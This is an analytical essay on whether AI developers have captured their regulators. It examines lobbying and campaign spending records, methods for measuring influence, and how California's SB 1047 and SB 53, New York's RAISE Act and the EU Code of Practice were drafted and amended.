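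Some labels also apply only if the reader has decided that the company is in the wrong. "Ethics washing" means posing as a guardian of safety or ethics without meaningful action, so a reader who trusts Anthropic and one who doesn't would code the same announcement differently. The study also recorded arguments that companies and officials used to justify capture. The most common, in 16 of the 100 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Some regulation does, and an economist with no connection to the industry might make the same argument.

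In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, Wallach complained that the concept "allows accusations of bad faith to be dressed up as value-neutral scientific evaluations". The taxonomy is open to this objection where its labels judge motives, but much less so where they describe a plain fact, such as an official owning shares in a company.

### Breaking a law without capturing anyone

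Apart from public debate, the most common category was evading the law. The readers found 17 articles in which companies disregarded existing laws and 14 in which they misinterpreted them. The laws included those on antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour.

If a developer copies a million books to train a model and the publishers sue, the developer may have broken copyright law, but no regulator has changed a rule or failed to apply one. If a court then makes the developer pay, the case is evidence that the law still works. A fine from a competition authority would also be evidence against capture, even though an article about it could add to the count of coded reports.

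Lawbreaking is relevant to capture when authorities repeatedly let it pass because of the industry's influence. Birhane and colleagues reasonably argue that the violations cast doubt on how effective enforcement is, but weak enforcement has other causes too. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing adverts by race. The interviewee thought rules went unenforced for as long as ten years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act.

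### What both studies leave out

Neither study meets Carpenter's three requirements for showing capture: a defensible account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it, and industry intent and action that plausibly caused the shift.

Wei and colleagues collected 14 possible goals for regulation but didn't choose between them. Birhane and colleagues came closer to a standard by citing surveys in which the public wants AI regulated. In one British survey, 72 per cent of respondents said stronger regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. But the people who coded the news reports didn't check each reported act against such a standard.

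The bigger gap is in estimating what regulators would have done without the lobbying. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, the law professor Cary Coglianese writes that "lobbying is observable; influence is not", because finding influence requires that estimate. Interviews could help if officials supplied successive drafts of a clause and said what each company had sent them in between. News reports could help if they recorded a minister's position before and after a meeting. Neither study included such comparisons systematically.

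Companies that lobby intend to influence policy, but the evidence on their motives is mixed. Some interviewees thought companies mainly wanted to protect their profits, while others thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect the public.

Wei and colleagues say they don't claim that American AI policy has been captured. Birhane and colleagues write that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", but also that their findings show the "breadth and depth" of capture and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. The press release, Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026), announced "249 cases fitting capture patterns". That figure counts labels on news articles, some of them for breaches of copyright or privacy law, but a reader could easily take it to mean 249 occasions on which a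 company had captured a regulator.

### Mapping before measuring

The best defence of both studies is that researchers have to know which mechanisms exist before they can measure their effects. Carpenter himself encouraged scholars, in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), to be more concrete about the mechanisms by which capture might operate. Birhane and colleagues offer their taxonomy as a source of hypotheses about how each mechanism affects regulation, and expect others to revise it.

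Information overload, for example, was on the list used in the 17 interviews, but only one interviewee thought it mattered in AI. Public comments on AI proposals would be one of the easiest places to see it, but Tran and colleagues found that businesses supply less evidence there than universities or civil society groups do. The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than others did, but found no reliable difference.

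They found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators through information, but they measured the evidence that commenters supplied, not its effect on the rules. Trade associations cited legal sources over three times as often as individual companies did, so companies may leave some of this work to their associations.

The interviews also give researchers a reason to study more than what is easy to count. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and donations in only four. American companies have to disclose much of their lobbying spending and many of their political donations, but nobody has to report agenda-setting such as persuading a senator's staff that China is the main issue.

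## Lobbying and campaign spending records

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million on lobbying the federal government and Nvidia spent $2.15 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Both companies lobbied on export controls, which Anthropic wants to tighten and Nvidia wants to loosen. Their combined $4.26 million in AI industry lobbying therefore includes spending on opposing sides of the same issue.

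### What companies have to disclose

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company that employs lobbyists must report every quarter how much it spent on lobbying, who its lobbyists were, which subjects and bills they worked on, and which parts of the government they contacted. It doesn't have to state what it asked for.

Anthropic (2026) reported a single total of $1.56 million for lobbying from January to March. The lobbying covered more than a dozen subjects, including a bill on chip exports, military procurement, AI in health care and the Census Bureau's budget. The company listed seven lobbyists and said they had contacted the House of Representatives, the Senate and the White House Office. The disclosure doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on any one bill, which senators its lobbyists met or what they said.

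OpenAI's reported lobbying subjects for July to September included antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors, although its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said publicly that the company needed no waiver. His staff may have told Congress the same thing or asked for something broader.

The law also leaves out many conversations. An employee usually counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of her working time, so a chief executive who phones a senator a few times a year doesn't have to register. Testimony, comments on proposed rules, written answers to an official's questions and remarks on a federal advisory committee don't count as lobbying either. A developer can therefore tell CAISI a great deal about its models without reporting any of it. Gifts to think tanks don't count as lobbying expenses.

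Campaign finance records provide more evidence of what donors want. A super PAC is a political fund that can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate's campaign. It reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission, along with the candidates its adverts supported or opposed. But a non-profit can pay for political adverts without naming most of its donors.

The EU's Transparency Register asks organisations which EU laws they track, how many people are involved in their lobbying and roughly how much they spend on it each year. Commissioners and senior officials publish their meetings with lobbyists, so an investigator can see who met whom, but not what the lobbyists asked for. Companies report their own figures, which leave out lobbying of national governments, even though those governments also vote on EU laws. A registered think tank has to name its largest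 donors but can leave out smaller ones.

### What they spent

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. Most figures come from two counts by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* covers 2024 and 2025, and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers the second quarter of 2026. Figures for 2024 marked "about" are calculated backward from the percentage changes in the first count. Anthropic's totals for 2024 and 2025 come from the database Legilist and from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's latest figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

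| Company | 2024 | 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 24.3 | 26.29 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet (Google) | about 14.9 | 16.62 | 5.3 | – |
| Microsoft | about 10.3 | 10.1 | about 3 | – |
| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.95 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 0.72 | 3.1 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | about 1.8 | 2.99 | 1.2 | 1.53 |
| X (owned by xAI) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.19 | – |

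The last row covers only X, formerly Twitter, so it may not include lobbying by xAI. Musk's other companies also lobby.

OpenAI and Anthropic together still spend less on lobbying than Meta, but their spending has grown much faster. Meta spent $5.1 million in the third quarter of 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), and $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending rose from at least $50,000 to $2.11 million over the same period. Meta's lobbyists also work on child safety and privacy, and its reports don't show how much of the total was spent on AI lobbying.

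In the second quarter of 2026, the six companies other than X paid for 324 lobbyists, including 111 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. Thirty-one of the lobbyists worked for outside firms that served two or more of the six companies. A shared lobbyist is only a weak tie between companies, because such firms often handle different subjects for each client.

Many other groups also lobby on AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on it at least once in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Even if all 324 of the companies' lobbyists had worked on AI, they would have been less than a tenth of that total. Some of the others opposed the companies. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers, which wants to protect copyright, spent more on registered lobbyists that year than Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government.

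Published lobbying totals can differ a lot. For the second quarter of 2026, Issue One reports that Alphabet spent $5.3 million, while Axios reports $3.57 million for Google. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight put third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million, although the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes this gap to accounting methods, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from the tax code and the other two don't. That makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with theirs, but it doesn't explain why the same three reports would produce two sums. The watchdog may have added fees reported by outside lobbying firms, which would count that money twice because a company's own total is supposed to include it.

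### Two campaign funds

The largest sums went into the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light national rules over state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Brockman gave as a private citizen, so a search for donations by OpenAI would miss his money. Birhane and colleagues also count Zuckerberg among the super PAC's founders, but *A deal not worth making*, in the AI newsletter Transformer, treats Meta's super PACs as separate.

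In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that advocates stronger AI rules and planned to support 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. Wilkins (2026) reported the gift in *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations*. The gift was nearly six times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of the year, and the public knows about it because Anthropic announced it.

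Opponents of AI regulation had far more money than its supporters. Leading the Future began with at least five times as much as Anthropic gave. Tech Oversight, a group critical of large technology companies, put the industry's payments to super PACs for the midterms at more than $190 million by the spring. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, said in October that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation, though Anthropic's gift is an exception.

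The two funds also started with different candidates. Leading the Future first opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Public First Action's first adverts supported two Republican senators who had already taken positions Anthropic liked. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had led the effort to remove the ban on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill, and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska had sponsored a bill to restrict chip exports to China.

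The number of winners a fund backs is a poor measure of its power. Tennessee and Nebraska usually elect Republicans, so victories for Blackburn and Ricketts would be weak evidence that the adverts worked. If a fund backed 40 candidates who each already had a 90 per cent chance of winning, about 36 would win even if its money had no effect. A useful study would compare the candidates a fund supported with unsupported candidates who had the same chances beforehand.

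Leading the Future's supporters hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. According to Transformer, the evidence that Fairshake had swung elections was weak, and its influence came mostly from marketing. But a reputation for defeating candidates could still affect legislation. A state legislator who sees a fund spend millions against Bores might quietly drop her own AI bill, whether or not he wins.

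### The companies that use AI

Large business customers have started to organise too. On 19 November, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council. In an open letter, they complained that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy (Madison Mills, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*, Axios, 2026).

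John Bailey, an adviser to the council, said that AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models, which leaves those businesses managing a risk they haven't been told about. He also worried about regulators abruptly shutting down a model after a safety problem, because companies may have built it into critical systems. An airline that used a model to reschedule its crews, for example, might have to cancel flights.

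The council's request on incident reports would put an extra duty on developers, but its members would often side with a developer over shutdowns. If an agency had the power to block models, as Amodei proposed in November, a developer with a blocked model could expect some of its largest customers to lobby for the model's release. They would be trying to keep their own businesses running, whether or not the developer asked for their help.

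The council's complaint is some evidence that developers get better access in Washington than other companies. However, its members want more influence, so they had a reason to exaggerate how little they had. The council also hopes to win over the public, which the super PACs evidently hadn't done. In Madison Mills's view, the midterm results had made public scepticism about AI increasingly clear.

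### Favours, persuasion and help

Companies may spend money on lobbying to buy a favour, persuade someone or help an ally. We could often tell which purpose a company had if we knew whom its lobbyists visited and when.

Groll and O'Halloran include the first possibility in their model, where an industry offers campaign money in return for a weaker law. Congress cares about both policy and money, and its payoff is

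−λ(x − x_C)² + (1 − λ)M

Here x is the strictness of the law, x_C is the strictness Congress prefers, M is the money Congress receives, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on policy. For Congress to accept x instead of x_C, the industry has to pay at least (λ/(1 − λ))(x − x_C)².

The same formula can describe individual senators. Suppose λ is 0.8, M is in thousands of dollars and an AI company wants a testing law with a strictness of 4. A senator who prefers 4 will vote for it without being paid. One who prefers 5 wants $4,000, and one who prefers 8 wants $64,000. A company that was buying favours would therefore spend its money on senators who slightly disagreed with it, and very little on allies or firm opponents. It would pay them around the time of the vote. If a committee got a new chairman, the company would start paying the new one instead.

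Lobbyists who relied on persuasion would also mainly target undecided members, along with opponents whose objections rested on a factual mistake. But they would approach these members before the members had taken a public position, and could stop once the members understood the argument. Other legislators who heard the same evidence from an independent expert should change their minds too.

If lobbying mostly helps legislators who already agree with the lobbyist, as Hall and Deardorff argue, lobbyists would meet with those legislators, especially the ones drafting the bill, and would start months before any vote.

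Capture and shared interests can be hard to separate, because a donation may buy the meeting at which a company then makes an honest argument. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of them campaign donors. The group told only a randomly chosen set of offices about the donations. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew. The experiment shows that money buys access, but it didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes.

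Lobbying disclosures can't establish an AI company's motive, since the company can write "Senate" without naming a senator. Congress could require companies to list the officials they contact, as a separate law already requires of people who lobby for foreign governments.

The campaign funds do name their targets. Public First Action's first adverts are consistent with helping allies, although they could also have been a reward for past positions. Leading the Future's attack on Bores doesn't fit any of the three motives well and looks more like a threat to other legislators.

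### What lobbying buys

In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), the economist Karam Kang studied the returns to lobbying using all federal energy legislation from the Congress of 2007–2008 and the energy industry's lobbying on it. She estimated a model in which companies decide how much to spend on changing a policy's chance of passing. Simply checking whether heavily lobbied policies passed more often would have been misleading, because companies also choose where to spend according to what is at stake.

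She found that spending had a statistically significant but very small effect on that chance. Even so, the average return on lobbying was over 130 per cent.

Both results can be true because so much money depends on these policies. Suppose a policy is worth $500 million to a company, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.46 percentage points. The expected gain is $2.3 million, a return of 130 per cent, but the lobbying changes the outcome less than once in 200 attempts.

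AI companies have even more at stake. Infobae puts Nvidia's market value at about $6 trillion. A decision on chip exports that raised that value by 0.01 per cent would be worth $600 million, about 280 times what Nvidia spent on lobbying in the third quarter. Nvidia would therefore have good reason to lobby even if it expected to fail nearly every time, so we can infer little about its success from the fact that it lobbies.

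Kang's estimates depend on her model of how companies choose their spending, and they cover one industry in one Congress. Energy companies had decades of experience in Washington, whereas OpenAI hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023. OpenAI's returns on lobbying could be lower because it is new, or higher because legislators know less about AI.

### Why spending rises

Anthropic spent $5.64 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. The increase is clear evidence of effort, but companies also lobby harder when the government threatens them. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline, and the company rushed to negotiate, according to Axios. The higher spending may therefore reflect trouble with the government rather than power over it.

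Amba Kak, a former FTC adviser who now helps run the AI Now Institute, thinks the lobbying has been more effective and has kept federal rules soft. In comments to the Financial Times, reported by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), she said that the industry had clearly lost its fight in Congress to stop state AI laws, but that it had still been a good quarter for the companies because very little else had changed.

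She could be right, but Trump wanted light rules anyway and chose Sacks, who agreed with him, as his adviser. We can't tell from the spending figures how much of the result was due to the President and how much to the lobbyists. Nor can we tell from them whether the rules are worse for the public than they would otherwise have been, which Carpenter and Moss would expect anyone who called this capture to show.

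Low lobbying spending doesn't rule out influence either. X reported $720,000 of lobbying in 2024, the same as Nvidia and Anthropic and less than every other company in the table. But Birhane and colleagues report that Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before that year's election, about 350 times what X spent on lobbying.

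## What companies asked for and what the rules say

Lobbying disclosures show what companies spent but not what they asked for. Some requests are public anyway, because developers write open letters to governors, send comments to federal agencies and announce which bills they support. Legislatures also publish successive drafts of those bills, so an investigator can often compare a developer's requests with the outcome.

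### Scoring a rule against a request

*Preference attainment* measures how close a final policy lies to what a given actor asked for. The investigator puts the policy and the actor's preferred outcome, called its ideal point, on the same scale. The score is

1 − |outcome − ideal point| / length of the scale

An actor that gets exactly what it wants scores 1, and one that ends up as far away as the scale allows scores 0.

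Suppose a scale of strictness runs from 0 to 100. A draft AI rule is at 80, developers want 30 and civil society groups want 90. The final rule is at 50. The developers are 20 points from their ideal and score 0.8, while the civil society groups are 40 points away and score 0.6. Under the draft, they would have scored 0.5 and 0.9.

The rule moved 30 points towards the developers, but this shows influence only if the developers caused the move. A budget cut, a new governor or an independent expert with a good argument could have moved it just as far.

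The draft is also only one possible starting point. If the legislature had rejected it, there might have been no rule, which is 0 on this scale. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, call this the reversion point. They measure how much closer the outcome is to an actor's ideal than the reversion point is. In the example, having no rule would have left the developers 30 points from their ideal, so they gained 10 points. The civil society groups would have been 90 points away, so they gained 50. The rule is therefore a victory for the developers when compared with the draft, but a larger victory for civil society when compared with having no rule.

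Dür and his colleagues asked European Commission officials about 112 disputed issues from 70 EU proposals made between 2008 and 2010. The officials placed the positions of 1,043 lobbying groups and companies on a scale from 0 to 100. One issue was the noise limit for car tyres. Tyre and car manufacturers wanted no change (0), and environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels (100). The final limits ranged from 70 to 74 decibels depending on the tyre's width, and the official placed this outcome at 75.

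On the typical issue, business was closer to the final outcome than citizen groups were, so the simple score would favour business. But 65 per cent of citizen groups did better than they would have with no new law, compared with 39 per cent of business groups. A companion article, *Measuring lobbying success spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014), found that results depend on whether a measure includes the reversion point, meaning the outcome if no new law passes, but much less on how it does so.

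Business did better when there was little conflict between groups and when the European Parliament was only consulted. The study covers only proposals that the Commission had already made, so it leaves out any that companies had talked the Commission out of making.

Stated positions can also mislead. A company that would be happy with 30 might ask for 10 as a bargaining tactic. If the rule ends up at 50, the company scores 0.6 and looks weaker than if it had asked for 30 and scored 0.8. Averages also hide which issues a company cares about most. Dür (2008) points out in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that a group that wins on only 20 per cent of issues may still be very influential if those are the ones that matter to it. A developer might accept losing ten clauses on record-keeping to win one on whether an agency can block its models.

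### Following one clause

Investigators who use *process tracing* look for the cause directly. They follow a clause through successive drafts and find out who met or wrote to the drafters between versions, what those people asked for, and how the drafters responded.

Suppose an agency's power to fine developers disappears between the second and third drafts of a bill. An investigator finds a letter from a developer, dated between the two drafts, asking for the deletion, and an email in which a legislator's aide forwards the developer's wording to the bill's drafters. Together, the letter and email are strong evidence that the developer caused the change. A letter written after the third draft appeared couldn't have caused it.

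Part of the chain is often missing because the important conversation took place in private. An investigator who insists on seeing every link will miss real influence, which is why Dür thinks process tracing tends to underestimate it. He thinks preference attainment tends to overestimate influence, and he recommends using both methods where possible. Interviews can fill some gaps, but lobbyists like to claim credit and officials like to deny being influenced.

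Investigators can also disagree about what counts as influence. Dür describes a study of an oil companies' association that kept the EU from setting up a fund to compensate victims of oil pollution. The study concluded that the association hadn't been particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür objects that the association got what it wanted. The same disagreement could easily arise in AI, where a computing threshold is a technical detail that also determines which companies have to obey the law.

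### Comments on federal rules

Public comments on proposed federal rules are the largest record of what companies ask for, and political scientists have used them to test whether agencies grant those requests.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that business commenters influenced the final rules and that other commenters didn't. Business had more influence where it supplied a larger share of the comments.

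In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) found a similar pattern at a later stage, when the White House reviews agencies' rules. In more than 1,500 reviews, a rule was more likely to change if only business groups had lobbied, but not if only public interest groups had. Companies may also have shaped a rule through off-the-record conversations before the public saw it. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee (2014) warns that research on comments often misses these conversations, in which lobbyists can change a proposal or keep it off the agenda.

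The best evidence on AI comes from Tran and colleagues, whose results weaken the claim that companies achieve information capture through public comments alone. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, a civil society group about nine, and a university nearly ten. Universities cited research articles roughly eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

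Comparing comments of equal length could hide a large number of long comments from businesses. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances, which found that regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials.

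The AI comments show little sign of such a flood. Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but they sent only 709 of the 2,664 comments. In the part of the study that traced who wrote the cited research, business comments also cited fewer works in total than civil society comments did, 748 compared with 1,302.

The study left out reports attached to comments, where a company might put a long technical analysis, though only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it was in preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. An agency may therefore find a company's own research harder to check, even if the company sends less of it.

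Tran and her colleagues couldn't test whether the comments influenced regulators, because many of the proposals and requests hadn't led to a rule.

*Hearing, Not Heeding* (Alexander Love, 2026) found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to protect their rules in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

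The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* reports that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Agencies agreed to more than half of the requests for clearer language but to far fewer of the requests for a change of policy. The 42 per cent figure doesn't conflict with the earlier one, because it is based on issues and the earlier one is based on citations.

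Love's finding is also compatible with the Yackees'. Suppose an agency cites 300 comments and changes its rule in response to 100 of them, 80 of which came from businesses. The agency made no change in response to most of the comments it cited, but the changes it did make were mainly in response to businesses.

However, much of the binding law on frontier AI has not gone through this process. It comes from state legislatures and the EU, where the evidence consists of drafts, letters and public statements.

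### Where the developers stood

The table gives each developer's public position on four of these measures. A dash means the developer took no clear public position of its own.

| Developer | California's SB 1047 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | A co-founder criticised the bill that the legislature passed. The company welcomed the version the governor signed. | Signed |
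| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted credit for following federal or EU rules, and welcomed the final law | Welcomed the version the governor signed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Belonged to trade groups that opposed it | – | Signed with reservations |
| Meta | Opposed | Called the final law a positive step | Belonged to an industry group that campaigned against it | Refused to sign |
| xAI | Musk supported it | – | – | Signed only the safety chapter |

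Several of these positions changed as the text changed, so it is important to date each one. A company that helped weaken a law and then welcomed it will look like a supporter if an investigator records only its last statement.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. In July Anthropic wrote to the state Assembly that it would support the bill if legislators changed it. Wiener announced amendments on 15 August.

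Anthropic wanted much less enforcement before any harm had occurred. The original bill let the state's attorney general seek penalties from a developer with inadequate precautions even if its model had done no damage. The amended bill still let him ask a court to stop a dangerous practice, but in most cases he could seek financial penalties only if there had been harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

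Anthropic also asked legislators to delete a proposed state agency for frontier models, the Frontier Model Division. Legislators deleted it but kept a smaller board. Anthropic wanted courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and the final bill allowed this. It also wanted to remove a requirement that cloud companies check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of computing, but the bill kept it.

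The letter came before the changes, the changes matched most of its requests, and Wiener publicly credited Anthropic with proposing several of them. This is unusually good evidence of influence, but Carpenter and Moss would also require proof of intent and of harm to the public before calling it capture.

Some of the changes may have another explanation. The bill was before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills cost the state, and a new agency costs money. Start-ups, academics and members of Congress had also complained about the penalties. Wiener needed votes and the governor's signature, so he might have made similar concessions even if Anthropic had never written. Drafts that his office prepared before the letter arrived would help show whether he had already planned them.

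Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he wasn't certain. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier safety instead and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Meta objected that the bill would discourage companies from publishing their models, because they could be liable for what other people did with them.

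Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. OpenAI, Google and Meta would score close to 1 for preference attainment, but their success is weaker evidence of influence than Anthropic's. Newsom said he objected because the bill covered models based on how much they cost to train, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He also said smaller models might be just as dangerous, but the companies hadn't asked him for a law covering those.

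He may have had other reasons. AI companies are important to California's economy, and several prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. An investigator would want to know what his staff had advised before the companies contacted them. If the staff had recommended signing the bill and changed their minds after meeting OpenAI, it would be fair to suspect that the lobbying mattered.

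### SB 53 and the missing audits

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier AI. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside risk assessment. The next month Wiener expanded SB 53, a narrower bill, to include many of these ideas. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

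The table compares the two California bills with both versions of New York's RAISE Act.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs | Close to SB 53 |
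| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

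SB 53 is much laxer than SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and describe how they followed it, but it does not generally ban releasing unreasonably dangerous models. For a developer that spent $200 million on computing for a model, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million under SB 53, compared with $20 million under SB 1047.

The experts' report, instead of lobbying, could plausibly explain much of this. Newsom rejected a stricter bill and then asked the experts for advice, and the new law resembles that advice. If the experts would have recommended transparency without any lobbying, Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 reflects agreement.

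The summer version of SB 53 required large developers to pay for a yearly outside audit from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement in September although the experts had supported outside assessment, so the report can't explain the change. The removal weakened the law, which makes it the first place to look for capture. Legislators may have been responding to companies, or they may have feared another veto or doubted there would be enough qualified auditors. Anthropic announced its endorsement a few days after the September amendments, but that timing doesn't show which changes it had asked for.

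OpenAI's main request, which it made to Newsom in August, was for California to treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or agreed to work with the federal testing centre. The final law lets state officials accept incident reports that developers make under suitable federal rules, but it gives no general credit for signing the European Code. OpenAI got at most a small part of what it wanted. Legislators may have added the incident-report provision for their own reasons, since states often try not to duplicate federal reporting.

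The charge that developers used SB 53 to keep out competitors looks weak. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the audit requirement dropped from the bill would have been one of the larger fixed costs. A developer trying to burden its smaller rivals would have wanted the duties to cover them and the audits to stay. But a law this light could still reflect capture if developers used their influence to weaken it.

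### How New York came to copy California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic thought it was too broad. He worried that it could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a risk to smaller companies. Its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, replied that the bill didn't apply to small companies. The AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Meta and IBM, called the bill unworkable and paid for adverts against it.

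In December Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of the text with language from SB 53. She and the legislature agreed on amendments, and she signed the bill that month. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for a first violation by 90 per cent. But they kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, both of which developers might have preferred to avoid.

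The developers did better under the amended law than they would have under the bill the legislature passed. But Hochul could have vetoed that bill, which would have left New York with no such law. Compared with that outcome, the bill's supporters gained more than most developers did, as civil society did in the example with the scale of 100. Critics who call the amendments a victory for the industry and sponsors who call the law a victory for safety may be using different starting points.

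Hochul had a plausible reason for her changes that didn't depend on lobbying. Once California passed SB 53, using similar language would keep developers from facing two conflicting sets of rules. Trump was also threatening to challenge state AI laws in court, and New York might have found it easier to defend a law that resembled California's. Wanting uniformity explains why the release ban disappeared, since SB 53 doesn't have one, but not why New York kept the shorter deadline.

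Industry pressure could explain both results if developers cared a lot about fines and release bans and little about deadlines, or if Hochul resisted some of their requests. The two explanations imply different events before December. Uniformity would be the better explanation if Hochul's staff had suggested matching California soon after Newsom signed SB 53, and companies applauded only later. The case for industry influence would be much stronger if her staff had accepted the original penalties until companies objected.

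The adverts and the campaign fund that attacked Bores show that opponents of the bill tried to influence the result, but Hochul's correspondence and calendar would be better evidence of whether they succeeded.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice details how they can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

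Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025. Birhane and colleagues, citing earlier work by others, write that the Code was "diluted at each stage" until protections for human rights became optional.

We can check this against the list of risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. The November draft put large-scale discrimination on the main list, alongside risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The March draft moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights to a list that companies could choose to consider. In the final Code, every signatory to the safety chapter must assess the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also consider whether other risks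 apply, including risks to fundamental rights, but the Code gives them much more discretion over these.

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers they had obtained. They reported that model providers had been invited to special workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Most of the roughly one thousand other participants relied on written comments and large online meetings, where they could vote for questions they wanted answered.

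The Commission argues that independent experts wrote the Code and that all participants could comment on the drafts. The AI Act also expressly lets the Commission's AI Office invite model providers to help draw up codes, while giving civil society, academics and others a supporting role. The drafters had good reason to consult the companies closely, since the companies know how their models work and the Code would be much less useful if none of them signed.

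The extra workshops are evidence that the companies had better access, but they don't show how the companies used it. To connect the workshops to the change in the list of risks, one would have to show that companies asked for that change and that the drafters had otherwise planned to keep discrimination on the main list.

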